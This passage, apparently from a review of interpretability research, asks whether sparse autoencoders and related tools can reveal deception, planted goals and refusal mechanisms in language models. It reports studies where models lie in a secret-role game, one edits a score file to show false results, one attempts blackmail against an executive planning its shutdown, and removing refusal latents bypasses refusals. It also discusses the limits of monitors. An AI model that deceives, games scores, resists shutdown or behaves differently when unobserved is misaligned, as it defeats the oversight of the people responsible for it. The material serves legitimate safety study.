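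Of the three latents that contributed most in the conversation SAE, two fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. In the general-text SAE, one of the top three fired mostly at the ends of the chatbot's answers, and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. An auditor reading descriptions of those two general-text latents would have little reason to connect either with refusal. The general-text SAE also had a latent that pointed somewhat more in the refusal direction, but it fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and seemed to represent references to harm in general.

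Kissane and colleagues also tested whether the model used the latents they found. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the best latent from the conversation SAE bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the best latent from the general-text SAE was less effective. This confirms that the conversation SAE found something the model uses. The team did not test the part of the refusal direction left in the error, so its effect on the model is unknown.

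The training text mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. An SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on general text, even when its activations came from the base model, before chat training. The likely reason is that harmful instructions are too rare in general text for a dictionary of this size to learn a latent for them. The study used only one small model, an older SAE design and a single SAE for each data set, and the authors called it an interim report.

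As with the medical SAEs, this remedy works only if researchers know in advance what to look for. It also may not cover unusual prompts, such as the garbled request whose refusal Ameisen and colleagues could not trace.

### "Deception" latents that stay silent

A dictionary can appear to have exactly the right latent and still be useless for detection. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave language models the transcript of a game with secret roles. Each model played the hidden leader of one side, and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some were tested in only two trials.

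The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope latents with automatically generated labels about dishonesty. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

They also tried to control lying in Llama 3.3 70B by turning related latents up or down. In this version of the game, the teams were snails and slugs. The model played the leader of the slugs but kept claiming to be a snail, and none of the more than 100 latents they tried made it tell the truth. Turning down a banana latent did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

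A simpler explanation of these results is that the labels were wrong or too broad, so the results don't show that the information about lying was in the error. A language model writes each label after seeing passages on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on stories about betrayal will get a label such as "deception and betrayal", even if it doesn't fire when the model under study says something false. Templeton and colleagues had given a similar warning about the lying and power-seeking latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The relevant information might also have been spread over many latents, or the model might have represented its answer as a move in a game and not as a lie.

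DeLeeuw and colleagues considered the second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* more encouraging. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the SAE latents when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters in a plot made without outcome labels. But the latents that distinguished them best had descriptions such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", so they may have detected only that a trade was taking place. Clusters in a plot are also much weaker evidence than a detector's score on new examples. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe all their results as preliminary.

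Evidence from reasoning latents also suggests that a latent can respond more to particular words than to the behaviour its label names. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that fired more on passages of reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. Many of them were therefore responding at least partly to words that often accompany reasoning. If deception latents behave in the same way, they will fail to fire on a lie that contains no words associated with deception, and will fire on an honest discussion of lying.

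### Finding a planted goal

SAEs have nevertheless helped auditors find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of auditors who did not know the goal then uncovered it, partly with SAEs.

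This success is compatible with the detectors' failure. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the negative results concern known concepts, while SAEs are useful for discovering unknown ones. To detect harmful intent, researchers can collect examples of it and train a probe. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no examples to train on, but can read through the active latents and investigate any that seem out of place.

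Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind when they checked which latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One latent fired on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other differences between the sets before the main experiment, removing accidental cues that the activation probe might also have learned. They remained interested in SAEs for exploratory work, such as the hidden-goal audit. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar problems in data sets by simpler means.

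One revealing latent may lead an auditor to a goal even if the dictionary misses most of the mechanism behind it. Ruling a goal out requires knowing how often such searches find a goal that is present, which can't be estimated from this audit. Several teams finding the same goal in the same model aren't independent tests, because their results all depend on whether that one goal is visible. A single success is compatible with a detection rate of 50%, or even 10%. A planted goal may also be easier to recognise than one that emerged during ordinary training, because the researchers built it around specific subjects, such as chocolate and reward models.

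### Words that a model could say, and everything else

The most extensive recent evidence about how much of an activation matters for a model's reasoning comes from a method that leaves far more unexplained than an SAE does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied several of Anthropic's production models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation at one token affects the network's final-layer vectors at that token and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. This gave one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

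They then approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, after the Jacobian, the matrix of effects they average. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so the J-space, treated as a dictionary, would have an FVU of at least 0.9.

The other 90% or more includes much that SAE latents describe, so it is not the same as an SAE's error. Only a small fraction of the SAE latents the team examined pointed along the J-space. The rest mostly related to syntax and other low-level processing.

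Despite its size, the J-space part had most of the effect on certain kinds of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without the word appearing anywhere. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this type, they used a separate method to find a direction for the unspoken step, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part on its own:

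| Part swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Trials in which the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came from changes it caused in the J-space at later layers. Testing an SAE's error would require the same kind of swap.

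The result also shows that safety-relevant information might take up little of the variance. The million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B leaves about 22% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.22), more than twice the largest share that the J-space takes up in Claude. The comparison is only rough because the models differ, and nothing suggests that an SAE misses the whole J-space. But a dictionary that explains 78% of the variance could still miss something as influential as the J-space.

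The large part outside the J-space also supports many tasks. The team removed the ten most active word directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on problems with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage.

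More targeted swaps showed that information can be present in the J-space without affecting the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was readable there whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping in "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A detector for "Spanish" would have fired in both cases, although only naming the language depended on what it detected.

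Conversely, in one task the model used information that reading the J-space would have missed. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number did appear in the J-space, and swapping its direction changed the answer to match.

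### Signs of misbehaviour in production models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to the model with the planted goal and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its answers. Both kept appearing, even for a question such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the goal. This is encouraging, but they knew the goal and so knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have seen those words in a list dominated by others such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

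A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of its answers, while the comparison model showed almost none. On requests unrelated to code, the model showed no sign of the problem. The training had produced misbehaviour specific to coding, so an audit limited to ordinary conversation would have missed it.

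Anthropic has also applied the method to transcripts from its safety assessments of production models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the capabilities and safety report released with the model, discusses a case in which the model received fabricated search results and left them out of its answer. The J-space contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, which suggests that it had identified them as an attempt to manipulate it. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it wrote the false figures.

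These examples give useful evidence about what a model was computing when it behaved oddly. In the Opus 4.6 case, however, the false figures were visible in the transcript, so the method helped explain misconduct that a reader could have found without it. Because the examples were selected, they also don't show how often the method would detect misconduct. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space, and they note that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass it, as continuing a Spanish passage does. The method also works poorly for concepts that have no single-word name, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network.

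The team also tested whether information in the J-space affected behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as the model read them. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the researchers removed directions for words indicating that the situation was a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Information that the model was being tested therefore affected its behaviour, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, calls the result concerning. The model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered trials, often giving ethical reasons.

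Another experiment gives an idea of how much of a safety-relevant change can lie outside the words that researchers think to examine. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them. The training also made the model more honest when nobody interrupted. They then removed directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, from both the original and the retrained model. The scores below measure dishonesty, so lower is better:

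| Test | Original model | Retrained model | Original, words removed | Retrained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Following a hidden instruction to deceive a user | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words reduced the retrained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03. In the second, the advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. The researchers removed fewer words in the second test, 63 compared with 176, and other readable words may account for some of the difference. The rest may come from changes that the method doesn't capture.

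## Arguments about how small the unexplained part must be

The teams that uncovered the planted goal in Anthropic's test model needed only a few revealing clues to follow up, not a complete explanation of the model. If they had found nothing, they would have had to ask whether the goal was in a part of the model their tools missed. How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends on whether researchers want to show that something is present in a model or absent from it.

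### Claims of presence and claims of absence

A claim that a mechanism is present can be well supported even when most of the network's activity is unexplained. Suppose a dictionary leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, but one of its latents fires when the model lies, and deleting that latent stops the lies without doing other damage. The unexplained 80% may contain other mechanisms for lying, but the evidence for this one is still valid. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue between AI safety researchers, discusses this contrast for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. One participant thought interpretability might help researchers find an input on which a scheming model tries to take over. Anyone could then run the model on that input and observe its behavior, without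 having to trust the explanation used to find it.

The same participant saw no comparable way to get strong evidence against scheming, because any unexplained component could contain it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%.

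The earlier Bayes' rule calculation, which started from a 10% suspicion, also applies to a search like this. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model and the search never raises a false alarm, the chance of finding it is the share of the model examined times the chance of recognising the mechanism if it is there.

| Share of the model examined | Chance of recognising the mechanism there | Suspicion after finding nothing |
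|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 5.3% |

The last row shows why reducing the unexplained part isn't enough. An auditor who examines almost everything but recognises only half of what matters still misses most of the benefit. Barez and colleagues describe how this could happen. A safety team picks the 1,000 SAE latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team has overlooked latents that contribute to deception but have harmless descriptions.

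Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how much they examined and limit their claims accordingly. For example, they might report that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is more honest, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about the other 90%. Such percentages also assume, as Barez and colleagues do explicitly, that a model's computations can be counted. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the field has no accepted metrics for how faithful or complete an explanation is.

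### How many rare behaviours a loss gap can hide

The scores researchers have are added loss and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Simple arithmetic shows that these scores can rule out little. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

Suppose a model does something unusual on one token in a million, and a dictionary misses the mechanism entirely. When researchers splice in the dictionary, the loss on those tokens rises by 10 nats, so the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 22,000. Averaged over all tokens, the omission adds

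10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

An added loss of 0.01 nats would be excellent by current standards, but it could include 1,000 omissions of this size. The nine dictionaries that Delisle and Tan compared added between 0.08 and 0.24 nats, enough for 8,000 to 24,000 such omissions.

Measuring such a small difference also takes a very large sample. Splicing changes the loss by a different amount on every token. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over N independent tokens has a standard error of 0.5/√N. For a gap to be twice its standard error, the sample has to contain

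N = (2 × 0.5 / gap)² tokens

Detecting a gap of 0.01 nats takes 10,000 tokens, and detecting a gap of 0.00001 nats takes 10 billion. The real numbers would be higher because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Even with enough tokens, researchers would learn only the total gap. To attribute 0.00001 nats of it to one missing mechanism, they would need a second dictionary that differed from the first only in including that mechanism.

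Looking individually at the tokens with the largest increases requires a far smaller sample than averaging. A random sample of three million tokens has a 95% chance of including at least one on which the behaviour occurs, and an increase of 10 nats is easy to spot if most increases are below 2 or 3. But there may be many false leads, because if one token in 10,000 had a similar increase for some harmless reason, the sample would contain about 300 of them.

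Neither method helps if the behaviour never occurs in the sample. A model that misbehaves only after seeing a secret password might process ordinary text for years without using the mechanism responsible, so that mechanism would add nothing to the average loss on that text. A low average can also hide errors that cancel, because splicing sometimes improves a prediction by luck. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is never negative on any token, but they would still miss the misbehaviour if the password isn't in the sample.

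### How large a missing direction can be

A similar calculation for the FVU starts from one direction in activation space. Let s be the share of the activations' total variance along that direction. If the reconstruction has no variation at all along it, the error contains everything the activation has there, which is s of the total. The other directions can only add to the error, so

FVU ≥ s

If a direction carries a share s of the variance, an FVU below s guarantees that the dictionary has not missed it completely. For a direction with 0.1% of the variance, the FVU has to be below 0.001. An FVU of 0.20, near the best that Gao and colleagues and Engels and colleagues measured with large dictionaries, is 200 times too large to rule out a complete miss, though the dictionary may still have captured at least part of the direction.

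Passing the test is also weak evidence. An FVU of 0.0005 could still leave half the variance along the direction unexplained. If the direction mostly varies for ordinary reasons and only occasionally because of a dangerous trigger, the unexplained half could include the variance from every token with the trigger.

The massive activations described earlier can make the test almost meaningless. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVU of 0.00037, which is below 0.001, so it can't have completely missed any direction that holds 0.1% of the variance. But the directions outside the dominant one together hold only 0.112% of the variance, so hardly any direction that an auditor might care about could hold 0.1%. The dictionary's FVU outside the dominant direction is 330 times too large to rule out that it missed a direction with 0.1% of the variance there.

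### How far the error can move one decision

The FVU and the added loss cover the whole model, but an auditor may care about one decision, such as whether the model refuses a request. Let g be a score for that decision, for example the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying, so that the model refuses when g is positive. The gradient ∇g is the vector of slopes that describes how g changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. To first order, meaning that one treats these slopes as constant, the error vector e changes the score by ∇g·e, and this can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

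|g(x) − g(x̂)| ≤ ‖∇g‖ × ‖e‖ (approximately)

Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and the dictionary leaves 20% of its squared length unexplained. The error then has a length of about 45. If the gradient has a length of 0.1, the error can move the score by at most 4.5. That can't reverse the decision if the score computed from the reconstruction is 6, but it might if the score is 2. Ruling out a reversal at 2 would require an error shorter than 20, which means leaving less than 4% of the activation's squared length unexplained. A close decision can therefore require a much better dictionary than a clear one.

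The bound describes the worst case, in which the error points exactly along the gradient. In 4,096 dimensions, an error of the same length in a random direction would typically move the score by only 4.5/64, or about 0.07. But SAE errors aren't random. In GPT-2 small, they did considerably more harm than random changes of equal size. For a single known input, researchers can run the network with and without the error and compare the scores, so they don't need a bound.

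A bound would be most useful for inputs that nobody has tested, but the gradient from one input can't be applied to others. The gradient can change abruptly even over the length of a single error vector. For example, a mechanism might subtract 10·(u − 5) from the refusal score when some quantity u is above 5, and do nothing otherwise. If u is 3 in the reconstruction, the mechanism's gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of any error is also zero. But if the error adds 3, then u is 6 in the real network and the mechanism subtracts 10, easily enough to reverse the decision.

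The plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 suggest that real networks behave somewhat like this. A safe bound would have to use the steepest slope anywhere between the reconstruction and the activation, and a conclusion about the whole model would need such a bound for every input. In a deep network, the bound would probably be too loose to rule out much. Researchers have proposed stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing and compact proofs, for explanations that are meant to hold over many inputs.

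### The case for explaining 99% or more

In the 2023 dialogue, the argument for near-complete explanation was that very little loss separates good language models from better ones. The participants measured performance against a baseline that predicts each token only from word frequencies. Suppose this baseline has a loss of 7.0 nats, a weaker model has 2.0 and a stronger one has 1.9. The weaker model achieves 5.0 nats of the stronger model's 5.1-nat improvement over the baseline, or 98%. An explanation that recovers 98% of the stronger model's performance might therefore explain only what the weaker model could already do. If the dangerous abilities are the ones only the stronger model has, they could all be in the unexplained 2%.

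One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimated that recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and that about 99% was needed. The participant called this rough arithmetic and wanted to check the numbers. In a comment on the dialogue, safety researcher John Wentworth attributed the 99% figure to Greenblatt and called it a reasonable day-to-day rule, but thought "many nines might be needed" for some purposes.

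Another participant found the argument compelling but questioned what it implied. GPT-4 was probably much better in a few crucial places rather than 1% better everywhere, so researchers might be able to study those places without explaining the rest. Some of the lost performance might also come from the test itself, because replacing part of a network can push the other parts outside their usual range. The reply was that researchers have no good reason to blame the test when the explanation might be seriously wrong. Either problem could lower performance, and the loss figure alone can't distinguish them. Even this participant thought that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require something like 99.9%.

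The same dialogue raised a deeper problem with a fixed percentage. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a clean result is if the model is safe than if it isn't. This ratio presumably rises gradually as researchers explain more, with no point at which a model suddenly counts as verified. One participant doubted that interpretability would ever justify a ratio above 10 for scheming, even if the research went well. A ratio of 10 lowers a 10% suspicion to 1.1%, as in the second row of the earlier table. The participant was pessimistic because a complete explanation of a large model might be an enormous program. Even with nothing left unexplained, people might understand each part of the program and still miss a scheme that arises from how the parts interact.

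Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work on GPT-4's dictionaries and on weight-sparse transformers, made the main recent case for aiming at full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that two models can behave identically in tests while only one is scheming, and that understanding their mechanisms could reveal the difference. He compares this to finding a software bug with a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once, while printing a few values gives only scattered hints. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

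Gao wants researchers to test explanations by substituting them for parts of the model and checking that performance doesn't drop. He reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, and he does not claim that the field is close to complete explanations. One of his nearer goals is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. His argument is therefore a reason to pursue complete explanations, but it does not support any present claim that a model lacks a hidden goal.

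The first reply to Gao's essay called full understanding unattainable because a large model has absorbed too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. A person could look up only the details relevant to each question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments would be enough, but backup mechanisms, like the spare name-moving heads in GPT-2 small, had made that seem difficult in practice as well as in theory.

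Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a good reason to keep trying, since researchers can repeat any experiment on a network exactly and measure every part of it. But it does not show that the finished explanation would be short enough for anyone to check.

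### The case for explaining only what affects the verdict

An auditor may not need to explain most of a network if most of it has no effect on the behavior being audited. Wentworth proposed looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determine an outcome. For example, someone who knows the amount, temperature and pressure of a gas can work out its volume without tracking molecules. If a few variables similarly determined whether a model deceives its users, auditors could ignore everything else, including most of the error vector. They could also make progress gradually, because each such finding would rule out many possible influences before anyone had a complete explanation.

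Researchers can test a proposal like this much as they test a circuit's faithfulness, by replacing all the other variables with values from a baseline sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a completeness test. If the outcome doesn't change, the chosen variables carried enough information to determine it on those inputs. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of unspoken steps in Claude come fairly close to this, because the part of a direction outside the J-space had little effect when they held the J-space part fixed. The outside part still changed more than 1% of the answers, and the prompts were simple.

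Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied to Wentworth's comment that circuit research already looks for small sets of variables, but doesn't recover 99% of the performance even on narrow behaviours, at least while the circuits stay reasonably small. Lucius Bushnaq objected that SAEs are nearly the opposite of what Wentworth wanted. Few latents are active at once, but the full dictionary contains more variables than the activation has coordinates, so it doesn't give a small fixed set that summarises the layer. Nanda thought it was enough for only a few variables to be active on any one input. Nanda may be right if the explanation is judged on one input, but judging it across all inputs involves the whole dictionary, because different latents can be active each time.

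The participants in the 2023 dialogue had considered a similar shortcut, which was to explain more than 98% of only the safety-relevant components. They worried that nobody could explain those components so precisely without also explaining the ones that feed into them. Barez and colleagues' example of harmless-looking latents raises another problem, which is how to decide in advance which components are relevant.

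The approach works best when the auditor can write down the decision as a score, such as whether the model refuses a given request or picks one answer over another. An auditor can't write a score for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of, so they can show that the error has little influence on refusals and still learn almost nothing about its influence on that goal.

### Whether rare features can be ignored

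Olah remarks in Anthropic's bulletin that rare features are less important, which is sensible for most purposes. Someone studying how a model writes code or answers medical questions can leave out a feature that represents one San Francisco coffee shop.

One can extend the argument to dangerous behaviour. A model that schemes against its developers has to plan, keep track of what they know and choose when to act. It presumably uses the same abilities for ordinary tasks such as writing fiction or negotiating, so these abilities should appear in the training data of any large dictionary. Nanda guessed in 2025 that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner, more structured part of a model rather than to its long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits.

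Even if he is right, the condition that activates the deception might be in the tail. The planning machinery could be common and well explained, while a rare feature determines when the model uses it against its developers. An auditor would then see normal-looking planning latents and miss the rare feature that triggers the deception. The model Anthropic trained to cheat on coding tasks is a mild example, since it showed no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to code.

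Frequency is also a poor measure of harm. If a harmful behaviour occurs on one token in a billion, and a service produces a trillion tokens a day, it occurs 1,000 times a day. It adds almost nothing to the average loss, but its consequences might still matter. Frequencies in ordinary text matter even less when someone chooses the input deliberately, as an attacker does when looking for a jailbreak.

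*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends pairing completeness tests with stress tests, because the smallest explanation that works on common inputs may leave out variables that matter on rare ones. A stress test uses prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms. If a behaviour occurs on one ordinary token in a million but on one in 100 well-chosen prompts, 300 such prompts give the same 95% chance of seeing it as three million random tokens. But the prompt writers have to guess roughly what kind of situation triggers the behaviour. Olah's point is therefore reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but much weaker as support for a claim that a model has no hidden goal.

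### The case for treating interpretability as one source of evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had put interpretability on the right track and that it had a real chance of maturing in time to matter for powerful AI. Some people went further and concluded that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect a deceptive model, since a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed this but came to reject it.

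He argued that critics of behavioural tests applied uneven standards. They rightly pointed out that a deceptive model could pass such tests, but they overlooked equally serious problems with looking inside the model. Dictionaries have errors and miss things. Researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't read them with these tools. He thought it was especially hard to prove that something is absent, and he didn't know whether that would require understanding 90% of the model, 99% or 99.99%. He expected no current method, internal or behavioural, to make the oversight of superhuman systems highly reliable, though he allowed that large numbers of AI researchers might change this. Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him for a podcast, summarises the change in his view as a move from a low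 chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal".

Nanda's team made this its strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main aim in favour of "proxy tasks", measurable tests that stand in for a real safety problem. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort that had gone into them.

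The team concludes that partial understanding was enough, and it was enough to show that the model would sometimes misbehave when it was less aware of being tested. If the misbehavior rate had stayed at 0%, the researchers couldn't have concluded that the model was safe, because they might have removed the wrong direction or only part of the right one. The example is a good argument for using incomplete tools to find misbehavior, but it doesn't show that researchers can use them to rule it out.

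Combining several incomplete methods can also strengthen the evidence that something is absent, provided that they fail for different reasons. Suppose an internal search and a behavioural test would each miss a hidden goal 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 4% of the time, and two clean results lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.4%. If they always miss it together, the second result adds nothing and the probability stays at 2.2%. Nanda's case for using interpretability alongside other methods depends on its failures being at least partly independent of theirs, so that it adds evidence even when it is no more accurate.

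A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that this approach is limited because developers who use a signal to decide which models to keep or how to train them also favour models in which the signal fails to appear. A deeper understanding might be more reliable under that pressure, because researchers could find the cause of a problem and correct it. Gao and Nanda's team mostly agree that both kinds of research should continue, but disagree about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

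These arguments have not produced an agreed number. The figures of 98%, 99% and 99.9% are informal estimates by individual researchers, who did not present them as standards that a developer or safety institute had adopted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks what level of error SAEs need to reach and how to convert a lower error into knowledge of what SAEs can do. It offers no figure and instead recommends judging methods by their results on tasks.

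The natural way to measure how often a method detects hidden goals is to repeat the planted-goal audit with many different goals and count the misses. This would measure the detection rate directly instead of deriving it from an FVU or a loss. To conclude with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 99% of such goals, researchers would have to plant about 300 different goals and find every one, which is a large but manageable number of trials.

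The result would apply to hidden goals in general only if planted goals resemble those that arise by accident, and a participant in the 2023 dialogue doubted that anyone could ensure this. If the people building the test models are limited to simple training methods, the planted goals could be easier to find than natural ones. If they can use any method, they can optimise the models against the interpretability tools, so the tools might miss a planted goal even when they would have detected a natural one.
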